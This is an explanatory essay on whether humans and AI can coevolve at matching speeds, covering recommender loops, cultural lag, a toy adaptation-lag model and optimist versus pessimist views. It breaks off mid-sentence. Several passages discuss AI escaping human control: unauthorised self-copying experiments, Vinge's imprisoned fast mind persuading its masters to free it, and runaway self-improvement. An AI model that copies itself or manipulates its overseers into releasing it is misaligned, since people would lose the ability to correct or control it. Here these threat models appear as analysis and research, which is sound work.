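# Human-AI coevolution: can people and AI change in step, or will one outpace the other?

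## What does it mean for humans and AI to coevolve?

Human-AI coevolution is the process in which people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems change each other over time. AI systems learn from the text people produce and the choices people make. The systems then alter what people read, buy, write and know, and this changed behaviour becomes material for the next round of training. Some writers expect a partnership that benefits both sides, while others expect it to break down because AI will change much faster than people can respond. The word "coevolution" comes from biology, where it has a narrower meaning than in casual use.

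### The word in biology

Two parties coevolve when a change in one helps to cause a change in the other, which in turn helps to cause further change in the first. The classic case dates from 1964, when the biologists Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven wrote about butterflies and plants. As the evolutionary biologist Jeremy Yoder retells it in *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”*, a line of plants evolves a new defence, escapes the insects that eat it and splits into many species. Eventually an insect evolves a way around the defence, and its descendants also split into many species, feeding on the newly diverse plants.

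In 1980 the ecologist Daniel Janzen objected that colleagues were using the word "coevolution" too freely. Under the test he proposed, a trait in one population must change in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population must then change in response to that change. He worried that two species can fit each other well without any shared history, because their traits may have been compatible when they first met. He later called this ecological fitting. Ehrlich and Raven's own case did not satisfy him, because the plants and insects in it respond to whole groups of enemies or hosts rather than to one particular partner. Yoder would include that case because he is willing to drop every requirement except reciprocity. Even this looser standard excludes some familiar pairs. Domestic cats have clearly adapted to living with people, but it seems unlikely that they have altered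 human evolution.

Janzen's warning also applies to AI. A chatbot that handles English idiom well on the day of its release fits its users, but that fit came from text people had already written, so at that point the influence runs only from people to the chatbot. Coevolution would require evidence that the chatbot changed people's behaviour and that this change then altered later chatbots.

Even in a well-studied case, it can take a long time to show that two species affect each other's evolution. Monarch butterflies feed on milkweeds, which defend themselves with toxins. Biologists measured natural selection on the plants' toxins in 2005, but Yoder notes that selection on the butterflies' ability to cope with those toxins wasn't measured until 2021.

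Coevolution need not be harmonious. The biologist John Thompson, in an essay on how to teach the subject, lists several forms it takes. Predators and prey can escalate, each putting more energy into attack or defence until other needs, such as finding mates, set a limit. Competitors tend to diverge, because individuals that need different resources do better. In mutualism, two kinds of organism, or two populations, both benefit from their relationship, though Thompson says they raise each other's fitness by exploiting each other.

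Relationships can also move from one form towards another. A parasite that can spread only from a mother to her offspring tends to become milder, because killing the mother early would end its own line. One that spreads by sneezes often becomes more harmful. Thompson adds that the outcome also depends on many other factors, including infection by rival parasites. Still, the example is a reason to ask what makes any given AI system spread, and whether that depends on its users doing well.

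### A complete loop: the recommender and its users

The most familiar human-AI loop is probably the recommender system, the software that picks the next video, song or product on a website. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) bases its account on these systems. It defines human-AI coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, and describes this cycle as potentially endless.

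On a video site, a viewer watches two clips about baking bread and skips one about football. The site records these choices along with those of millions of other viewers, and its engineers train the recommender on them. The recommender then offers more baking clips, and the viewer watches more of them, perhaps buying a proofing basket and losing touch with football. The site records these new choices too, and the engineers use them in the next round of training. The viewer and the recommender have each changed partly because of the other, and each change contributes to the next. This example meets the reciprocal standard, unlike the newly released chatbot.

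Librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before recommender systems did. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders make this influence more pervasive, persuasive, traceable, rapid and complex. It is faster partly because a company can retrain a recommender with little or no human oversight.

Evidence for the whole feedback loop is limited, and much of the research covers only one half of it. In an experiment on Twitter, for example, one group of users saw the newest posts first and another saw a personalised feed. Personalisation amplified political messages, and it amplified those of mainstream right-wing parties more than those of left-wing ones. The experiment shows how the recommender affected what people saw, but not how their reactions then changed the recommender. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the usual data record what users chose but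 not what the platform had recommended beforehand, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their recommenders. The researchers call for data on the recommendation, the reaction and the retraining in each cycle. Without knowing how often platforms retrain, outsiders cannot tell how fast the loop runs.

### What changes on the human side

Different aspects of humans change at very different rates. Genes pass from parents to children, so a noticeable genetic shift in a population usually takes many generations of 25 to 30 years each. Human genes therefore barely change on the timescale of present AI development.

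Culture changes faster than genes do. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. A population's knowledge, skills, norms and institutions evolve through variation (people try different things), social learning (they copy one another) and selective retention (they keep some things and drop the rest). AI now contributes to all three processes. Image generators create new variants, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommenders affect which variants survive. People, in turn, choose which AI systems to keep and which to abandon.

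Culture changes faster than biology. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in technologies from the archaeological and historical record, such as the width of arrowheads and the length of houses, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Over a year, the typical technology changed by about 2.2% and the typical animal trait by 1.4%. Over a thousand years, the figures were about 42% and 6%. He expects culture to be faster because people can improve a technique on purpose and pass on the improvement, and because they can learn from anyone, not just their parents.

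Perreault also found that both cultural and biological change appear faster when measured over shorter intervals, because over long periods change stalls or reverses. Comparing AI's progress over six months with cultural change over six centuries will therefore exaggerate the gap, even if the gap is real.

Cultural traits spread at very different speeds. Farming and city life took thousands of years to spread, while new gadgets spread in months, according to an essay on cities, *Schrödinger’s What is Life?—Complexity, Cognition and the City*. The pace of change in institutions such as courts, schools and regulators is harder to measure, because Perreault's method needs a trait with a length or a width, which a legal system lacks. A fair guess is years to decades, given how long it takes to pass and apply a law or to bring a class of children through school.

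A single person can learn much faster than that. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' moves in the board game Go barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

| What changes | How the change passes on | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Human genes | From parents to children | 25 to 30 years |
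| Institutions | Law, custom, schooling | Years to decades |
| Other culture | Imitation and teaching | Months for a gadget, thousands of years for farming |
| One person's skill | Practice and instruction | Hours to years |
| An AI lineage | Retraining and release | Three months to a year |

### What changes on the AI side

In the bottom row of the table, an AI lineage is a set of AI systems, such as the GPT or Claude model family, that share inherited weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training methods or policies. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) put that cycle at three months to a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations for every human generation.

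The ratio is striking, but it sets AI against the slowest thing on the human side. Culture does not wait for a new generation of people. The ratio also counts rounds without saying how much changes in each. In a companion paper, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model the change per round. Each member of a population inherits a probability f of taking one of two actions, and the environment rewards that action with probability p. In the long run a population grows fastest when f equals p. When it does not, the expected loss of growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

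p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If the environment rewards the action 80% of the time and the population takes it half the time, the loss is about 0.19, meaning roughly 17.5% less growth per generation than was possible. Lo and Zhao then count how many generations it takes for the loss to fall below a chosen level.

Whether people and AI can change in step depends on how each improves. In Darwinian evolution, a population improves only as its well-suited members multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Each mechanism is faster than the one before, provided learning works well enough. These results are proved for a simple model, not measured in real systems.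 But they suggest that AI differs less from people than it does from genes, because human culture also passes on what people have learned.

People disagree about whether AI lineages evolve in a Darwinian sense. The usual test, from the biologist Richard Lewontin, requires that individuals vary, that some variants leave more descendants than others, and that descendants resemble their parents.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and adapt one another's work. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But "siblings", two models adapted from the same parent, were on average more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite, since siblings are two steps apart and a parent and child only one. The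 pattern probably arises because developers push adapted models in the same directions, for instance from many languages towards English alone. The study compared the models' labels and descriptions, not their weights or behaviour, so it shows only a fairly superficial resemblance.

Inheritance among models can also take forms that are rare or absent in animals. Developers can merge several models into one, with results that depend on the method. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that training a new model on the average of its parents' outputs cancels the benefit of having several parents. However, merging specialised language models in a way that preserved the strongest contribution of each produced a model better than any of the originals.

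Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but only minimally, because improvements jump between rival lineages, new versions arrive in leaps, and people decide which systems to copy. They compare AI to domesticated animals, whose traits depend on what the breeder wants. They add that a domesticated animal need not be safe, since some people breed dogs to fight. The biologist Paul Rainey goes further in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He argues that today's language models show "persistence without descent" because their makers keep updating them and they do not reproduce.

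Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, maintains that AI has been totally domesticated so far. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that this may not last. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, which they see as a route from human-controlled breeding to uncontrolled evolution. But Boudry too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating systems, so they differ mainly over how near the danger is.

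Humans and AI can coevolve even if AI systems do not form a Darwinian population. Each only has to change in response to the other, and on the AI side a recommender that engineers retrain every night is enough. How AI systems are selected matters more for predicting which traits will accumulate, because deliberate breeding favors different traits than open competition does.

### Three claims, and two ways of falling behind

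Talk of humans and AI "evolving together" tends to run three claims into one:

1. People and AI influence each other.
2. The influence benefits both.
3. The two change at comparable speeds.

People and AI can influence each other without both benefiting. Pedreschi and colleagues review a study that simulated software for sending police to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, their reports go back into the software, and it sends still more of them to the same places. Over time, the simulated distribution of crime drifts away from the historical record, so the feedback loop leaves the police worse informed about where crime happens.

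A benefit to an AI lineage can mean that more copies run, on more computers, for longer, whether or not the systems have feelings or interests. A lineage can depend on people without benefiting them. As Lo and Zhao point out, it may draw on human resources but gain no advantage over its rivals by contributing to human welfare. This report calls coevolution harmonious only when it leaves both parties better off.

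Changing at comparable speeds is also different from benefiting each other. A predator and its prey can keep pace for a very long time while doing each other only harm. Comparable speeds need not be equal, either. In this report, two parties are in lock-step if each can respond to the other's changes before those changes do lasting harm. A slow party can manage this if the changes are mild or if someone notices them early. One party outpaces the other when it changes faster than the other can respond.

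One side can outpace the other, meaning change faster, without becoming more capable. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the related example of the rabies virus, which manipulates far cleverer mammals. Conversely, a Go program whose weights no longer change may beat every human player, while the players can keep studying its games.

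The worry about AI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system makes further improvements. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

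## Who proposes that humans and AI can evolve in harmony, and why?

A century before Good, the English writer Samuel Butler imagined machines overtaking people and gave a reason why people might be no worse off. In 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand, he sent a local newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He wrote that machines were improving very quickly while animals and plants changed slowly, and that machines would one day rule. But they would still need people to build, fuel and repair them, so Butler expected them to treat people kindly, as people mostly treat the horses and dogs they depend on.

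Butler was at least half joking, and his letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. But some writers still argue that machines will be good for us because they need us. This is one of several arguments for expecting people and AI to change together to the benefit of both. Other writers rely on good design, people's long record of adapting to their tools, or the possibility that people and AI will merge.

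### Mutual dependence

The historian George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for a book in 1997. He treated software as a new kind of replicator, comparable to genes, because people and computers host programs, alter them and pass on copies. Dyson was not especially hopeful, and suspected that nature favored the machines.

The engineer Edward Ashford Lee used the idea to argue for optimism. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, Lee compares a lift controller, whose designer specifies every behaviour in advance, with Wikipedia or a banking system. Those systems grew over decades without an overall plan, and with many failures, as programmers recombined and altered older code. Lee borrows a French philosopher's remark about the fishing boats of Brittany, which builders copy from older boats. A badly made boat sinks before anyone copies it, so in a sense the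 sea designs the fleet. Lee suggests that, by the same logic, teenagers rather than engineers may have designed Snapchat.

Lee uses the word "technospecies" for a population of programs that can exchange parts. Wikipedia, one of his examples, runs on electricity, repairs vandalism to its own pages and spreads with human help. People and such software depend on each other, and people care for and develop the programs that reward them. Lee calls this a classic symbiosis and thinks software that does not benefit people "likely fails to propagate".

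Most of this describes how software already develops. Lee also predicts, cautiously, that people and AI will go on depending on each other. He thinks people cannot control the evolution of AI but can nudge it, and he advises nurturing codependence because he thinks it makes symbiosis more likely than annihilation.

In *The Coevolution*, Lee (2020) rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that every part of a technology comes from a deliberate human decision. In his view, people are a source of mutations in technology, and the technologies that survive shape the people who make the next changes. Lee concedes that this will not reassure anyone who fears losing control of AI.

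Lee also warns that rapid coevolution is dangerous to individuals. Evolution works partly through death, and he expects programming languages and whole careers to die out along with failed programs. A symbiosis that benefits humanity on average could still ruin some people, such as a fifty-year-old translator whose trade has disappeared.

The weak point in the argument is the word "benefit". In Lee's account, successful software earns its makers an income, which pays for more software. A program therefore needs someone willing to pay, who may not be the person it affects. Advertisers pay for a video site, so the site can profit when a viewer stays up until three in the morning watching it, even if that is bad for the viewer.

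Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly argue in *Evolvable AI* that even if AI companies select for obedient models, the platforms that build on them may select for engagement, and the market may reward an early release over a safe one. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more of its active ingredient. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people are still doing the selecting in such cases. Tobacco companies, for example, designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from their pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. He is right about that, but cigarettes still count against Lee's argument, because they depended completely on people and sold extremely well, yet killed a large share of their long-term users.

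The cigarette example also shows why speed matters, which the argument does not address. Many people eventually turned against smoking, but factories had been mass-producing cigarettes for more than half a century before epidemiologists firmly linked them to lung cancer around 1950. A product's dependence on people protects them only if they can discover that it harms them, and give it up, before the damage has gone too far. If an AI lineage changes every few months, a new version may appear before anyone finishes studying the last one. Lee himself points out that software, unlike any living thing, can be copied perfectly and can travel at the speed of light, but human judgement about which software is worth keeping does not have these advantages.

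### Partnership by design

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to deliberately build a partnership with computers as close as the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the fig, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect.

Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For instance, he plotted graphs for hours and then saw at once what they meant. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample. Still, the record suggested a division of labour in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, and computers would calculate, plot and test.

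Licklider's paper recommends symbiosis between people and computers, but he thought it was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. He also expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years".

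Licklider also described a failed form of partnership. In some automated systems of the 1950s, the remaining operators mainly did jobs that engineers could not feasibly automate. They were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. Nothing in his design prevents a symbiosis from turning into this as computers improve, because once a computer frames better hypotheses than its human partner, anyone who wants results has a reason to leave that work to the computer.

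Licklider did discuss a "speed mismatch", but he meant the speed of calculation. A large computer of 1960 was too fast and too expensive to leave waiting for one person, so he proposed that many users share it. Sharing was a good answer to that problem, but it does not help when a computer's abilities improve faster than its users can revise their part of the work. On that second problem, he assumed only that there would be a "fairly long interim" before machines could do without people.

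The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, put more weight on changing people. In his 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he described tying a brick to a pencil to show how a clumsier tool slows writing. If all pencils were like that, he argued, people would write less and organise their thoughts differently. A better tool could have the opposite effect, provided its users also learned new methods. He imagined a writing machine that could assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones, so that a writer could try several arrangements of an argument before choosing one.

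Engelbart therefore recommended developing tools, language, methods and training together, with researchers using each improvement to help make the next. Like the loop Good proposed three years later, this one is self-improving, but it includes people. They would have to relearn their work about as quickly as the tools change. That looks harder now, and one OpenAI researcher resigned in December 2026 to work on the problem. *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026) quotes the researcher's plea to pace AI progress and make people smarter with brain technology first.

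### Continuity with earlier tools

AI may need no special partnership with people, because people have always changed along with their tools. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took roughly this view in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), which describes thousands of "thinking tools", such as language, that multiply what a human brain can do. People learned arithmetic and the alphabet, taught them to their children and reorganised their lives around them, all without growing larger brains. On this view, AI is another such tool, and much of what a chatbot can do comes from human writing.

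Lee quotes and shares Dennett's forecast that AI systems will stay dependent on people while people become "more warily dependent" on them. The forecast holds only if the future follows the trajectory of the past, and Dennett thought people only partly control whether it does. He worried less about machines taking over than about people giving them authority "far beyond their competence".

That worry suited the systems of 2017, but AI has since become more competent. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, notes that language models can now support planning, and that AI agents can store records of their experience and draw on them later. As systems become more competent, each decision to hand something over to them becomes more reasonable, and staying wary gets harder.

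*Becoming human in the age of AI* (2026) draws on prehistory to argue that the adaptive capacities that let *Homo sapiens* thrive on every continent will also shape human coevolution with AI. This may well be true, but it doesn't show how well people will fare. The historical record is also biased towards success, because everyone alive descends from people who lived through the arrival of farming, writing and guns, and many of the societies that those changes destroyed left nobody to describe them.

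A shared origin does not guarantee shared interests. Rainey gives the example of transmissible cancers. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial tumour that arose from the cells of one devil and now spreads from animal to animal as a lineage of its own. Much as AI came from people, the tumour came from devils, but it still harms them.

The continuity argument can overlook speed because people had time to adapt to most earlier tools. Writing took about five thousand years to reach most of humanity. Rainey notes that tools and practices from other groups could transform a population's surroundings within a few human generations. That was fast by past standards but much slower than AI, whose generations last months.

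The futurist John M. Smart is unusual among the optimists in openly accepting the difference in speed. In his history of life, each new kind of network, from cells to brains to technology, has been faster than the last by orders of magnitude. He argues that the older networks do not disappear but reorganise their relationships with the new one and improve their symbiosis. Bacteria do still exist, but their survival does not rule out many losses along the way, and Smart's account includes a change in who holds power.

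### Union

If people and AI became parts of one thing, their interests might coincide, and the gap in speed might stop mattering. Biologists know of several such mergers, which they call major evolutionary transitions in individuality. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells joined into animals, and two ancient microbes combined into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. In each case, parts that had reproduced separately began to reproduce as a unit.

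In 2025 Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, suggested that people and AI could become a new evolutionary individual in the same way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they point to: AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education, and people increasingly rely on it to remember and decide things. In the future they imagine, people would provide energy and reproduction while AI served as the informational hub. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the opening of their article, which pictures a worldwide AI system that cannot copy itself but probably modifies its own code. Rainey and Hochberg present these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts.

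Rainey has since argued that a human-AI combination would count as a union only if the combination itself reproduced and passed on its traits, which today's combinations do not. This could happen if AI systems started reproducing on their own and then formed alliances with people, who would need ways to punish or drop a partner that cheated. It could also happen if society ensured that every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, an example he first gave in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). Children would then resemble their parents partly through their AI, and natural selection could act on person and AI together.

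The inheritance scheme assumes that the AI would change slowly, but developers update their systems many times within a single human generation. If they sent every family the same updates, the differences between families' AIs would soon disappear, and selection could no longer favor one AI over another.

In Rainey's example, a business could evolve without waiting for human generations. Firms compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and decision rules in a portable AI system, its owners could copy that system to a new site and hire new people around it, which would give the firm something like offspring. Competition would then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey thinks these firms would probably select, train and keep staff who complied with the AI's routines.

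Hochberg calls a human-AI transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", arguing that many earlier transitions took some autonomy from the parts but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. A stable whole can still leave one of its parts worse off. When two microbes merged into one cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now supplies energy under the nucleus's control. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

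His warning is also hard to reconcile with the pair's advice. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, they want people to steer towards cooperative integration while maintaining human agency. But if the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition, as Rainey writes, keeping human agency may mean stopping short of union with AI.

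A working group at the same institute, a centre for research on complex systems, is more enthusiastic. It met on 17 and 18 September 2026 to discuss symbiogenesis, in which organisms combine to form new kinds of life, as an alternative to seeing AI as either a master or a tool. The sociologist James Evans, one of the organisers, says in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* that AI might in some sense become "part of us". The group has no results yet to support this way of thinking, and it has yet to publish its position paper. Google paid for part of the meeting, and two of the four organisers work there.

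There is little sign that a union has begun. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from ordinary tool use to a shared system of memory and thought. A driver may depend on a navigation app, but the app remains an external aid. Shi judges that stable two-way routines between people and AI are emerging but that the highest level is "not established". In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks agrees that current trends do not yet amount to a major transition, though he thinks a human-machine symbiosis would be one.

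Some hope for peace through separation instead. *Pan-Evo* (2024) compares the split between information carried by people and information carried by AI to the first stage in the formation of a new species. It suggests that people and AI could divide up the environment rather than compete for it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, doubts this because people and AI draw on common resources. An AI system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive.

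Szathmáry helped create the theory of major transitions, but he and his colleagues use it to give a warning rather than to propose a union. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which digital organisms, left to evolve without human control, reliably produced cheating, parasitism and deception. They also worry about human-controlled breeding, because developers breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people stay in charge, whereas farmers who bred cows for milk did not make them harder to fence in. Unlike the proponents of harmony, they include speed in their argument, and Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

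Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them any harder to control. But chess programs can only play chess, so they are weak evidence about systems that can write code or persuade people. He also thinks that if some AI systems did escape human control, docile ones would help hunt them down, and the result would probably resemble the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He allows one exception, an AI that improves itself so rapidly that it wins before anyone can respond. He finds this very implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey, though he notes that *Homo sapiens* wiped out several species of large animals in the late Pleistocene.

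## Why might a large difference in speed end coevolution?

Boudry's one exception, an AI that improves too fast for anyone to respond, is an extreme case of a more general argument about speed. Applied to people and AI, the argument runs:

1. Coevolution requires each party to respond to changes in the other.
2. Responding takes time. People have to notice a change, find out what it does to them and agree on something to do about it.
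3. If AI changes enough in that time, people's response suits conditions that have already gone.
4. A response to vanished conditions has little effect on what AI becomes next.
5. So beyond some ratio of speeds, people stop influencing AI while AI goes on influencing them. Only one party then shapes the outcome, and coevolution has ended.

Suppose an education ministry takes two years to write rules for chatbots that answer pupils' typed questions. By the time teachers receive the rules, pupils have agents that can research, write and submit coursework unaided, so the ministry has responded to a product that pupils no longer use.

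The fourth step is the weakest, because a late response can still have an effect. A law written for an obsolete product may also apply to its successor, and developers still train language models on text that people wrote decades ago. Even without that step, the argument shows that people can fail to keep pace with AI, since AI can do lasting harm before they respond. That would be enough to ruin harmonious coevolution, even if people kept some influence over AI.

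### From factory accidents to runaway machines

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of a culture change at different rates, and that this causes trouble because they depend on one another. Machines and other material things usually change first, and the laws, customs and beliefs people need to live with them follow later. Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag".

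Ogburn tested the idea on workplace accidents. Under the old common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence, which worked well enough when most people used hand tools. He judged that by some point between 1850 and 1870, American railways and factories were injuring enough people to justify automatic compensation. No state had a general compensation law in force until about 1910. He roughly estimated that industrial accidents killed 300,000 men in the forty years before that.

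Once the first laws were in force, others followed quickly, and by January 1922 all but six of the 48 states had one. Most of the lag therefore came before anyone acted. Ogburn thought this was partly because many legislatures met only every two years, and partly because the workers who needed the laws were not the people who passed them. Both obstacles could also slow a response to AI.

In Ogburn's example the law eventually catches up, but the next change may arrive before it does. According to the profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought inventions tend to accumulate exponentially, because a larger stock of them offers more combinations to try. If inventions speed up and legislatures still meet every two years, a new lag will begin before the last one has ended.

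Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about much shorter delays. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. This is dangerous even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operators, just as a driver who reacts too slowly will hit a wall even though the car has no intelligence.

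Wiener thought that people might lack both the time and the information to intervene. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

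Like Licklider's "speed mismatch", these examples concern how fast a machine operates, not how fast it changes. But a machine that learns can change faster if it operates faster, because it revises its methods as it gains experience. Wiener knew of a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He wrote that, to prevent disasters, people's understanding of their machines should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance.

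He added that the trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. People act much faster than science, for which 50 years are like a day in a person's life. A single scientist sees too little of the process to judge where it is heading.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) observed that animals mostly solve new problems no faster than natural selection does. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to run such trials faster still and to design their successors on ever shorter time scales, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

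Vinge used a thought experiment to explain why he did not expect people to contain such a machine. In it, masters who think a million times more slowly than you have locked you in a house. In what feels to them like an hour, you have more than a century to plan. Vinge had little doubt that you would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough. He did not expect a dog's mind, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years, to arrive at a single human insight. The runaway growth in intelligence he described therefore depends on machines designing better minds as well as faster ones.

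### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would have happened if the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had taken place within ten years. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

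The danger comes from technology speeding up while people and institutions do not. If everything sped up tenfold, including people's thoughts, events would take the same course in less time. To illustrate the mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the last century with all its technology arriving on schedule but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of progress in under ten years is more likely than not. They expect AI advisers to help people make decisions, but expect the speed of human brains and the fixed schedules of institutions to slow those decisions down. They say such rapid progress would bring problems people should prepare for now, though they do not claim it would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

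A nuclear crisis is an unusually hard test because a few people must decide quickly and cannot reverse the decision. Most of a society's responses are slower and less dramatic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Of the paper's arguments, the one about culture relies most on speed. Some ideas and customs spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Societies slowly build up what the paper calls cultural "antibodies" against them, such as wariness of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games. Even these took decades to develop, and the process was painful. AI can create and test new variants much faster, which might produce more compelling conspiracy theories or more polarising political stories. New hazards could then appear before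 people have learned to recognise the old ones.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that this danger would remain even if AI systems kept producing only what appeals to people. They expect a similar problem in the economy, where AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt. Companies would still have to follow wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, but would face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Slow regulation would therefore speed up change in the economy by giving companies another reason to replace people.

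Speed is secondary in the paper. Its main concern is that economies and states will stop needing people, which could happen slowly. The claim about antibodies also lacks measurements. Nobody has compared how long societies took to become wary of spam with how long they are taking to become wary of AI companions, so it is hard to say how close they are to being overwhelmed.

### A simple model of the lag

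A small model helps to separate the ways in which people might fall behind. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let x stand for what the current state of AI demands of people, in skills, rules and habits, and let z stand for how far they have adapted. People close a fixed share r of the gap each year:

dz/dt = r(x − z)

With r = 0.2, people close about a fifth of the gap each year. If AI stopped changing, they would halve the gap in about three and a half years.

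If x grows by a steady amount k each year, the gap widens at first. A wider gap makes people adapt faster, until z is also growing by k a year. From then on, people stay behind by a constant k/r, which for r = 0.2 is five years' worth of AI change.

If x grows exponentially at a rate g, the gap grows without limit, but z settles at a constant fraction of x:

z/x = r/(r + g)

With r = 0.2, people have about 91% of what AI requires if x doubles every 35 years, but about 13% if x doubles every six months.

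| Share of the gap closed each year (r) | x doubles every 35 years | x doubles every 5 years | x doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 59% | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 94% | 59% |

The fraction depends only on the ratio of g to r, as the speed argument supposes. The top row represents an institution that runs about 50 years behind a steadily changing world, roughly as American compensation law did. (An r of 2 means that people respond within about six months.)

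In the worst case, x goes to infinity at a definite date, which might happen if AI sped up its own improvement strongly enough. The fraction then falls to zero. On the simplest curve of this kind, x is inversely proportional to the time left. Ten years before the date, people with r = 0.2 hold 72% of what AI demands, so society would seem to be coping fairly well. They hold 30% one year before the date and 6% one month before.

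The model overstates how fast people can adapt, because it assumes they always close the same share of the gap, however large it is. When x doubles every six months, z does too, and no legislature could keep that up. If people could adapt only by some maximum amount each year, their share would fall towards zero under any lasting exponential growth.

However, the model does not support the claim that influence ends beyond a particular ratio of speeds. As g rises, people's share shrinks smoothly. The model would produce a threshold only if it included a limit on how large a gap people can bear.

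### Populations that fall too far behind

In the 1990s, the population geneticists Michael Lynch, Russell Lande and Reinhard Bürger developed models to find out how fast an environment can change before a species dies out. As Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, if the best date for a population of birds to lay eggs gets earlier every year, the birds adapt slowly at first and fall behind. The further behind they are, the greater the advantage of laying early, so the population evolves faster. Eventually it evolves as fast as the best date shifts, but stays a constant number of days behind it.

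*Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives the size of that distance in Lynch and Lande's model as

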